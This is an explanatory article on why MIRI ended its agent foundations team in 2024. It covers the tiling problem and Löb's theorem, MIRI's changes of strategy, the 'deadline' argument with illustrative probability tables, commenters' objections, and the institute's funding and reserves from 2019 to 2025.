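# The contraction of agent foundations research and the signals that preceded it

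## Agent foundations research, MIRI, and what counts as a contraction

Agent foundations is research on the mathematical and conceptual basis of agency, such as how an agent can reason about itself, its successors and a world that contains it. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue what people want from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started the agenda and was long its main employer. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. A contraction could mean the end of one team, a fall in the total amount of work, or a fall in agent foundations' share of the growing field of AI alignment, and any one of these can happen without the others.

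The case for doing this work early rests on an analogy with chess. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recall an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations and backtracks. No computer can build the full tree, but after Shannon, programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligent agents in general. Working devices have often come before the theory that explains them, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that order too dangerous for a machine smarter than its makers, since good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour outside them.

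They also chose problems that few other people were studying and that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve along the way. The field was therefore small by design, and a few people joining or leaving could change any headcount by a large percentage.

### When can an agent trust its successor?

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem of trusting a later self with the example of visiting a new city. You might plan your driving route in advance, but you trust your future self to work out the individual steps. The problem is much harder when the later self is more capable, as when an AI system rewrites its own code or builds a replacement. The replacement is worth building only if it is more capable, but then the original cannot work out in advance everything it will do, or the original would already have all the replacement's answers. Researchers call this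 the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Because of it, the original's trust has to rest on general facts about how the successor reasons.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives exact definitions of trust and tiling. One agent trusts another if, when given the chance to modify it, the first does not prefer to. A set of properties "tiles" when each earlier stage of an agent trusts the later stages in this sense, so that the properties persist over time. If the properties include whatever makes the system safe, a tiling result guarantees that the system will not want to remove them.

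*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) contains the first attempts at such a result, which concerned agents that act on proofs. The original agent, A, takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal. A is considering building B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T. A does not know what B will do, but it knows that B will have proved each of its actions to be good. To approve B, A must also be able to infer "this action is good" from "T proves that this action is good".

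That step looks harmless, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. Write □P for "P is provable in T". Löb's theorem is then:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if T can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then T can already prove P. So T can prove the step from "provable" to "true" only for statements it could prove anyway, and A can vouch only for those of B's actions that A could have checked itself. The Vingean principle rules out that kind of checking. A system that proved that step for every P would prove every P, including false ones. One workaround is to give B a weaker system than A's that A can prove sound. But B's successor then needs an even weaker one, so the agents lose reasoning power with each generation.

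Demski and Garrabrant also describe what goes wrong if A trusts B without a proof. An agent that trusts its future selves for no reason tends to be consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it can always count on doing it later. A good theory has to avoid both this failure and the one that comes from requiring a proof.

Two more recent papers get around the obstacle in different ways. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie much of game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. It then constructs two logics that avoid this. Demski and colleagues use probability instead, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason probabilistically.

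Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that picks a whole policy at once, choosing the one with the highest expected utility. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The two have equal utility in a fair world, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

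The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles all its future responses in one computation never has to trust anybody. They prove a second theorem for an agent that decides each case separately, but they must assume that a policy that is better overall never looks worse when the agent judges its actions one at a time. The agent then trusts itself, in their words, because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then look for more realistic assumptions, and they present all of this as a sketch that is far from practical advice.

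Twelve years of work on tiling have produced partial answers in idealised settings. That is a normal pace for foundational mathematics, but it makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. A funder or manager can see that a theorem is correct without knowing whether it brings a safe AI system any closer.

Tiling is one of several related problems. Another is logical uncertainty, in which a reasoner knows all the rules of a system but cannot tell what follows from them, like someone who has the full plans of a Rube Goldberg machine but does not know which chute the ball will come out of. Decision theory concerns how an agent should evaluate actions it will not take. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an agent using standard causal reasoning defects, although the copy is certain to make the same choice. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded agency" for what these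 problems have in common: unlike someone playing a video game, a real agent is part of the world it acts in, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff.

### MIRI's phases

MIRI has changed course several times, and agent foundations was at the centre of its plans for only a few years.

- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the organisation to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Around 2003 it turns to alignment, after Yudkowsky decides that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality.
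- **About 2006 to 2012:** It concentrates on building communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning.
- **2013:** Agent foundations becomes the main focus.
- **2017:** The main effort moves to a separate, mostly unpublished and engineering-heavy programme ("the 2017 directions"). In December 2020 MIRI announces that this programme has largely failed.
- **2021 and 2022:** MIRI looks for new plans and supports agent foundations on a smaller scale.
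- **2023:** Policy and communications take priority, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

Agent foundations was MIRI's first priority from 2013 until early 2017, then a secondary programme for the next seven years at the institute where it began. Late in that period, *MIRI updates* announced that the team would leave at the end of June 2024. It added that Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers, and that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had originally "sponsored" the team. A sponsor here is a person or body whose judgement decides whether a team continues, even if they don't fund it.

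### Two meanings of one name

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced what became the agent foundations agenda simply as a technical research agenda. In July 2016 MIRI retitled the overview paper "Agent Foundations", partly to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on advanced machine learning, that it was about to pursue in parallel. The name referred to one organisation's list of problems, but other people soon took it to be the name of a subject.

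The two meanings of "agent foundations" caused a misunderstanding in a forum exchange after the December 2020 announcement. A commenter had taken the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI staff member objected that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 directions, while work on agent foundations was continuing. The commenter used the term for any research aimed at a foundational understanding of agency, and counted the 2017 directions as an attempt at that. The staff member used it more narrowly, for work on the problems of the original agenda or on the embedded agency problems, which are mostly the same list with one addition.

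Each of them was right about the subject they had in mind. On the commenter's reading, there was a contraction in December 2020 in the broad sense, which covers all work on the theory of agency, because MIRI's largest attempt to understand agency had failed. In the narrow sense, which covers only MIRI's agenda, nothing shrank that month. In June 2024, the narrow agenda lost the only institution that had built a team around it, while the broad subject lost one employer. The broad sense is the better default for "agent foundations", since the subject does not depend on who funds it, and the narrow one can be called "MIRI's agenda".

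### Count and share

A contraction is a lasting fall in the people, money or output of a research agenda. Each can fall as a count or as a share of the field's total. Some invented figures show how much the two measures can differ.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the whole field | 50 | 600 |
| Researchers in agent foundations (broad sense) | 10 | 12 |
| Their share of the field | 20% | 2% |
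| Of these, working on MIRI's agenda | 10 | 4 |

The number of researchers in agent foundations, broadly defined, has grown by a fifth, but their share of the surrounding field has fallen from 20% to 2% because that field became twelve times larger. This drop could have happened without anyone leaving. Keeping the old share would have taken 120 researchers. MIRI's agenda has contracted in both number and share. The table can therefore be accurately described as showing growth, steep decline or moderate decline, depending on the measure and the definition of agent foundations used.

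The count of researchers also matters more than their share of the field for whether the tiling problem will get solved, because twelve people can run a seminar and check one another's proofs just as well when 588 others work on something else. The share is more useful for predicting what the next generation will work on. A newcomer who encounters the field at random will come across agent foundations one time in fifty rather than one time in five, and if newcomers follow what they see, a low share today may lead to a low count later.

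Neither number changes just because a team ends. If five researchers lose their posts and all five continue independently, the count and the share stay the same. Their work is less secure, but the numbers may not reflect that until savings or grants run out.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economics has useful terms for asking whether anyone could have seen a contraction coming. Leading indicators turn before the economy does, coincident indicators turn with it, and lagging indicators turn after it. New orders for durable goods are a leading indicator, for example, and industrial production is roughly coincident. In 1937, as the United States was sliding back into recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best show when the slump was about to end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in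 six weeks. Moore (1983), in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, traces the modern system of indicators to that list.

Whether an indicator is leading, coincident or lagging depends on the chosen target. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) explains that economists combine employment, production, income and sales into a coincident index, which the leading index is designed to forecast. In a research field, the natural target is the number of people working on the agenda. Papers are a good candidate for a lagging indicator because they appear months or years after the research. *Understanding Trust* is dated March 2025, eight months after Demski lost his post at MIRI along with the rest of the team. Taken alone, such a paper could be late output from the old programme or a sign that the work is continuing.

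Lead time is the interval between a signal becoming publicly visible and the event. It is erratic even in economics. Steinberg reports in *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* that one version of the American index turned down five months before the peak of July 1953 and twenty months before that of August 1957. Public visibility matters for MIRI because it published little about the 2017 directions, so a doubt its leaders held privately gave outsiders no warning until they announced it.

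A false alarm is a signal of decline that no decline follows. The Conference Board's leading index began to signal an American recession in July 2022. When the signal lapsed in February 2024, Dan Burns of Reuters (2024) noted in *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* that output, hiring and consumer spending had grown at above-trend rates throughout. Forecasters can demand stronger evidence before they raise the alarm, such as three monthly declines in a row, but according to *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, that rule gives less advance warning. Steinberg adds that under such a rule the index missed the recessions of 1981 and 1990 altogether.

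Moore remarks that "false signal" is not easy to define. The indexes he studied fell in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67 without a recession following, but each time the economy slowed relative to its long-run trend. The signals therefore correctly forecast growth below trend, even though they were false alarms about a fall in output. Claims of decline in agent foundations have the same ambiguity, because a warning sign can accurately forecast a fall in share even when the count does not fall.

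Moore tested his indicators on twelve turning points between 1948 and 1975, using data that had not been used to choose the indicators. At the peaks, 89 percent of the timing comparisons for his leading group were leads. In agent foundations there is only one team closure to study, which is enough to establish the order of events but far too little to estimate how often such signals correctly predict a contraction.

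## How MIRI's leaders lost confidence in the work and ended the team

The agent foundations team stayed at MIRI for seven years after the institute moved its main effort elsewhere. In those years MIRI's leaders announced a new chief executive, a new strategy and the failure of a research programme, but none of these ended the team. MIRI announced the team's end in a short newsletter item in 2024.

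### 2017 to 2020: a different programme fails

In July 2017, MIRI told newsletter readers that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting changes in staff (MIRI, 2017). Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left, and Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined full time. Herreshoff had co-written the first tiling paper, and Demski later wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant. So MIRI was still hiring people with a background in agent foundations in the year it made other research its priority.

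That new priority, the 2017 directions, was an attempt to build AI in a different way. Developers train nearly all modern AI systems with gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps until the network performs well. The network often works without anyone knowing how. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find practical foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent and would make the AI possible to align. MIRI described the work as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of cognition whose workings people could see, along with experiments on particular alignment problems.

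In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the 2017 directions, but added that the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, though he and many others at MIRI still had some hope that the theory was sound. Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved on to new experiments.

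The "failure" was therefore a loss of confidence by two people, and no experiment or proof had settled the matter. Sponsorship works this way when results are hard to judge from outside, so a programme can fail in this sense while its researchers still believe in it.

Agent foundations was in a better position that December. MIRI wrote that it had been running many other research programmes alongside the 2017 directions, and it named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year:

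- **Cartesian frames**, by Scott Garrabrant, is a way of describing agents. The usual model starts with an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them. Garrabrant treats that boundary as something that depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation, which suits an agent that is part of its world.
- **Infra-Bayesianism**, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct, but an agent smaller than the world cannot hold a complete model of that world in its head.

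Demski picked out four pieces of his own work, including an argument against standard causal decision theory that he called "a large-ish decision theory result". In the forum exchange about the December 2020 announcement, a MIRI staff member pointed out that MIRI was cutting back only the research directions it had started in 2017. Agent foundations work at MIRI continued until mid-2024.

The announcement still mattered for the team. Soares had abandoned the 2017 directions partly because they were moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. The same reasoning would apply to agent foundations once he and Yudkowsky judged it too slow.

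### 2021 to 2023: a team of the same size with less behind it

For the next two years MIRI had no main research plan. In January 2024, MIRI said that it had looked for more promising plans during this time, talked with other people working on AI risk and written up its own views. It had also given "smaller-scale support" to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 directions. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, so a headcount would not have shown that MIRI's leaders had stopped trying to expand it.

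Yudkowsky's public statements were becoming bleaker. Late in 2021 he called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In April 2022 he announced, half as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive, and that people should work to improve its odds even if they expected to lose. Two months later he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can) to kill everyone.

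These posts were about alignment as a whole. MIRI judged that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other researchers were working on questions that did not address the main difficulty. This view gave agent foundations some protection, because its sponsors doubted that it would succeed but also thought little of the alternatives and saw no obvious place to move the team's support.

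Public reaction to AI in 2023 gave MIRI's leaders an alternative to technical research. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic about the time remaining. The response to warnings also surprised them. Yudkowsky's March article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide stop to large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a United States Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's explanation for its new direction depended on both its reduced hopes for technical solutions and its increased hopes for politics.

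In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, had become chief executive. He had started on trial in February and officially in June, so outsiders learned of the change months later. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. In handing over to Bourgon, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths.

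According to the same announcement, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund research, on top of what MIRI funded as an organisation. A line of work could in principle survive with any one of the three as its sponsor. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a similar account of its budgeting, saying that people ask whether something is worth doing and then look for the resources. The employee also thought that projects had a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned them.

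However, MIRI had also just hired a research manager, Lisa Thiergart, whose duties included supporting and growing research teams. A reader in October 2023 could reasonably have concluded that research was becoming less important at MIRI but the existing teams were safe.

### January to June 2024: the decision

Bourgon set out the strategy in full in January 2024. MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue to invest in "a portfolio of research". He expected the first two to take priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical alignment work would succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer, but he also wrote that the alignment programmes would continue and that the research team would expand.

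A note to the post added that Soares and Yudkowsky both believed people are not yet intelligent enough to be trying to solve technical alignment. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by running human minds on computers ("uploading"), and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI had more hope, but Soares and Yudkowsky were the ones who had set up and sponsored the agent foundations team. Their doubt was more serious than one about timing, because extra years will not help present-day researchers much if present-day humans are not capable of solving the problem.

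In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, MIRI repeated that it was "continuing to support various technical research programs". In the June newsletter, it announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of that month. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had progressed rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about this kind of work producing important results in time. They had moved on to other priorities.

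Senior leaders had considered at least two ways of keeping the team. One was to refocus it on work they had more hope in. The other was fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have become an independent group within MIRI's legal structure. MIRI would have received donations on the team's behalf, restricted them to the team's use, and handled its legal and financial administration. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. MIRI rejected both options, saying only that parting ways "made the most sense".

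The second rejection is more informative than the first because fiscal sponsorship would have let the team raise its own money and set its own agenda without MIRI's leaders having to believe in the work. Their refusal suggests that they wanted a cleaner separation than a change in funding would give. One forum commenter thought a separation might help both sides because MIRI could be more controversial in its advocacy and the researchers could raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. It is unknown whether MIRI's leaders had this in mind.

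MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar", described it as a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces, and did not criticise it. At the end of 2025, the employee who described MIRI's budgeting, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. An institution can think this highly of a team and still close it if it thinks that good work will come too late.

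### The deadline argument

Soares gave the first version of the argument in December 2020, when he wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that sufficiently slow work was better abandoned. He was writing about the 2017 directions. MIRI's reason for ending the agent foundations team was the same argument applied to different research. It runs as follows:

1. Alignment theory helps only if it is ready when somebody builds the first dangerously capable AI.
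2. That may happen within a few years.
3. At its current pace, the theory will take longer than that.
4. The theory will therefore probably come too late, and the people and money behind it would do more good elsewhere.

None of these steps depends on the quality of the research. For this purpose, an excellent proof that arrives a year late is worth no more than a poor one. A shorter forecast for AGI also strengthens the conclusion, even if the researchers work as well as before.

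In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated the time until AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One researcher's estimate of 52 years pulled up the mean, and the majority expected AGI in under ten years.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the time until AGI follows an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of AGI arriving in the next year, if it has not arrived yet, is always the same. If the median is *m* years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is

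P(AGI later than *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

The chance halves every *m* years. If the research needs 15 years, also an illustrative figure, then with MIRI's median of 9 years it finishes in time with probability 2^(−15/9), or about 31%. If the median falls to 5 years and the research stays the same, the probability drops to 2^(−15/5), or about 13%.

| Time the research needs | Median 5 years to AGI | Median 9 years | Median 30 years |
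|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 68% | 89% |
| 15 years | 13% | 31% | 71% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 2% | 31% |

The numbers should not be taken as estimates of anything MIRI believed. The poll collected one forecast from each of several people, and the median of those forecasts is not one person's probability distribution. Forecasters may also think AGI becomes more likely each year as the technology improves. And real research can be useful before it is finished, since a good definition or a proof that some approach cannot work may help someone who never sees the complete theory.

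The risk that the theory would come too late doesn't by itself explain the decision to stop, though. A 31% chance of having a working theory of trustworthy agents in time would be very good, and few people who thought humanity's survival depended on the result would close a small team with those odds. MIRI's leaders also needed to believe that the theory would take far longer than 15 years, that it might never succeed, or that they had a much better use for their efforts.

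They seem to have believed all of these to some degree. In the discussion below the January 2024 post, a reply giving MIRI's side described the belief behind its strategy as "we're very likely generations away from solving alignment". If two generations are about 50 years, the bottom row of the table applies, where the chance with a median of 9 years is 2%. If humans are not yet smart enough for the problem, as Soares and Yudkowsky believe, the odds are even lower. As for better uses, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

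So the decision depended less on when MIRI's leaders expected AGI, and more on how hard they thought alignment was, than their brief announcement suggests. Their estimate of the difficulty is also harder to check. AGI forecasts can at least be compared with events, but nobody knows how long an unsolved theoretical problem will take.

### Was slow progress good evidence?

Several readers of the January 2024 post disputed its estimate of difficulty. One guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the alignment problem and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, which would make their failure weak evidence about what others could do. The commenter gave the example of physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter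 added that conceptual progress often looks from outside like one person "doing some weird thing over there" until everybody suddenly understands it.

Even the simple model gives this point some support. It treated the research time as known and fixed at 15 years. If that time is also random, with an exponential distribution and a median of 15 years, the chance that the research finishes before AGI arrives is 9/(9 + 15), or about 38%, instead of 31%. With a median of 5 years to AGI, the chance is 25% instead of 13%. Uncertainty helps most when time is short, because the research can then finish first only through an early breakthrough, which a fixed schedule rules out.

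The comparison to Einstein is generous, however, because people remember him for succeeding, and there is no similar record of small groups that worked on a deep problem for decades and got nowhere. The commenter's argument supports having more people try different approaches, but it less clearly supports keeping one particular team, some of whose members had worked within the same tradition for years.

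Another commenter had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. The commenter thought MIRI was overconfident back then that it could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment, and now seemed overconfident about how hard alignment would be. MIRI did change its mind substantially on this question, which is a reason to hold the newer view with less certainty. But one would also expect such a change from people who tried something for years and learned that it was hard.

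### What is a pause for?

The announcement of the team's departure drew a different objection. MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and a halt is useful because it gives people more time to work. A commenter asked why MIRI would not at least offer fiscal sponsorship to research on problems that somebody would have to solve eventually. Even if the plan was to wait for a generation of genetically enhanced geniuses, the commenter argued, it would surely be better to give them as much earlier work as possible. Another reader said the aim was to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights, which is zero if nobody learns anything during the delay.

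A MIRI representative replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The representative said its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, but considered the work's existence a net good. MIRI was open to alignment and other projects, whether or not their value depended on a pause.

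This reply answers the charge of inconsistency. MIRI had decided only that this research was not its best option, not that research would be useless during a pause. And since the researchers meant to continue independently, closing the team did not reduce the rate of insights to zero. But the reply weakens the deadline argument. If a ten-year halt began immediately and the research continued throughout, a theory that needs 15 years would need only five more when AI development resumed. With a median timeline of 9 years, its chance of being ready in time would rise from 31% to 68%. So someone who wants to stop the research because timelines are short should become more interested in it as a halt becomes more likely.

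MIRI thought that humanity was very unlikely to survive without a halt. On that view, the cases with a halt are the ones worth preparing for, even if they are rare, and the deadline is not the main obstacle in those cases. MIRI could answer that it never expected a halt to be likely, and a 10% chance of one would raise the overall chance of finishing in time only to about 35%, but the cases with a halt would still be the ones worth preparing for. The remaining reason for the closure is Soares and Yudkowsky's opinion that present-day humans cannot do the work well enough. MIRI's other premises give a reader who rejects that opinion little reason to accept the closure.

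### Could AI finish the theory?

One commenter had written, but not published, an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team. The commenter argued that AI systems might be able to speed up research for a period before they become dangerous, and that theoretical work should be ready to take advantage of it. The third step of the deadline argument relies on the work continuing at its current pace. If AI could do in months what takes people decades, a team's most valuable product might be a set of clear questions to give it.

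AI has since become much better at mathematics. In June 2026 MIRI pointed readers to an OpenAI model that had solved a well-known open problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. That makes the letter's premise more plausible than it was in 2024, but only for part of the work. An Erdős problem comes with an exact statement, and a proof settles it. Much of agent foundations consists of finding the right statement, as with the attempts to define what it means for one agent to trust another. Even if a system could prove any theorem it was given, somebody would still need to notice when a theorem assumes too much. But this is also a reason to have people working on the definitions before the period of fast AI research begins, which was the letter's aim.

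Soares and Yudkowsky hoped for help from enhanced humans rather than from AI. The disagreement is about whether there will be a period when AI is capable enough to help with alignment and still safe to rely on. People who expect such a period should want theorists preparing for it now, but others will see little value in that work.

The commenter who wrote the open letter rejected MIRI's reason for ending the team but ended up supporting the separation on practical grounds. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money, manage themselves and choose their agenda, than in one that was "not hopeful about their work".

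### The research manager's dissent

The January 2024 post also included a "dissenting perspective on this overall choice" from Lisa Thiergart, the institute's new research manager. She signed her note "Lisa", and Bourgon thanked her by her full name at the start of the notes.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to communications and policy in the short term. Over the medium and long term, she thought its comparative advantage was greater in research, and that it should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers. She wanted the research to support regulation, for example through safety standards and ways of measuring whether a system meets them. MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to contribute theoretical frameworks. She also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from major regulatory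 success in the next one to three years.

Thiergart's proposal would have kept the agent foundations programme's knowledge but changed its purpose, similar to the new focus that MIRI's leaders later considered and turned down. It also avoids much of the deadline argument, because a framework for a safety standard can be useful within a year or two even if the full theory takes fifty. However, the researchers would have had to leave the deepest problems, which were the reason the team existed.

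Another critic wrote that MIRI, by "giving up", had demoralised young people who might otherwise have worked on the problem. A second commenter replied that people should do what they think works and not pretend to have hope to encourage others, but had also found MIRI's decision demoralising. If the first critic is right, a sponsor's loss of confidence can reduce the total number of researchers by more than the size of the team. Two comments are too little evidence to say whether this happened.

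### MIRI in 2026

In December 2024 MIRI was still setting up the new teams its change of strategy required (MIRI, 2024). By the end of 2025 it had two teams, communications and governance, and it continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Its main project that year had been their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

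The two men have not lengthened their estimates of the time remaining. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reported in October that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

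MIRI now works mostly to change those odds through politics. In March, MIRI (2026) asked supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring two of its staff. Its June newsletter introduced AI StopWatch, a channel where its writers publish daily news and commentary about AI. They cover jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that readers who come for the other subjects will also listen to the warning about extinction. MIRI also published an opinion article in *The Hill* calling on the United States government to lead a global halt to frontier AI development, and Soares argued for a halt in debates and interviews.

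The Technical Governance Team is the main research group that MIRI describes in that newsletter. It had six new papers accepted for a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In late 2025 it compared four ways governments could respond to AI that is on course to surpass humans, and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The team then wrote a sample treaty to show how governments could carry out a halt.

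## Funding before and after the team's closure

MIRI had more money than usual when its leaders gave up on the 2017 directions. In April 2020, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, awarded it $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2020). Together with the rest of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021.

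That December, in the same update that reported the failure, MIRI expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Its central estimate had been $6.8 million, and most of the difference came from relocating staff and other precautions during the pandemic. Besides Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million, it had received $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, and about $1.1 million from others. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and wanted to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

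### Income, spending and reserves

Even more money arrived five months after the announcement. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The two gifts made up 78% of MIRI's income for 2021. Cryptocurrency prices were very high that spring, so the size of the gifts probably depended as much on the market as on the donors' opinion of MIRI's research.

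The figures below for 2019 to 2024 come from MIRI's tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2025 figures are MIRI's estimates from late that year and exclude money from its winter fundraiser. The last column shows net assets divided by the year's spending.

| Year | Income ($M) | Spending ($M) | Net assets at year end ($M) | Years of spending covered |
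|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | no figure yet | about 7.1 | about 10 (reserves) | 1.4 |

Income in 2021 was $25,558,423 according to that year's filing, which confirms the $25.6 million given in secondary sources. It fell by 93% in 2022, two years before the agent foundations team left.

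Part of this fall is an accounting effect. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. If we count each instalment in the year MIRI could first spend it, income was about $12.5 million in 2021 and $4.4 million in each of 2022 and 2023, only slightly below 2019 income.

MIRI also held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. In December 2024 it explained that it had not needed one because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions". Its low income in 2022 and 2023 was therefore partly a result of its leaders' earlier loss of confidence. MIRI's reserves fell below its target of two years' spending only at the end of 2025, about eighteen months after the team had gone. It then ran a fundraiser with a goal of $6 million.

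### Why reserves hide a sponsor's doubts

An organisation with reserves *R* that spends *S* a year and takes in *I* can continue without any cuts for

*R* / (*S* − *I*) years

With MIRI's 2023 figures, this is 19.7 / (6.9 − 1.9), or about 3.9 years. MIRI would not have had to close anything for lack of money until late 2027. The team left in June 2024, six months into that period.

Financial reserves let a sponsor keep a team it no longer believes in, because it doesn't have to choose between that team and other uses of the money. A poorer institute would have had to defend agent foundations to donors in 2021 or cut it, but MIRI could keep the team for years, until its leaders decided to end it. Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so they gave the funder no say over which of MIRI's teams survived.

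Income is a poor early signal that a team in this position will close. It can rise after the sponsor has lost hope, as it did in 2021, or stay low for years without forcing a closure. Money was tight when agent foundations was MIRI's main focus. In its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI described itself as "still fairly funding-constrained". It spent $5.1 million from 2013 to 2016, less than it spent in 2020 alone.

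Money may still have played some part in the decision. MIRI was hiring for its new communications and governance teams, and early in 2024 it expected to drop below two years of reserves by the end of the year. It avoided this because its expenses were lower than expected and its investments did well. Scott Garrabrant's pay and benefits came to about $207,000 in 2023. A hypothetical team of five researchers at that rate would cost about $1 million a year, or 15% of MIRI's spending.

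MIRI did not use the closure to shrink. Its spending fell by only 5% in 2024, and it expected to spend more in 2025. *MIRI updates* reported that the institute also turned down fiscal sponsorship for the team, which it would have had good reason to accept if it simply could not afford the researchers.

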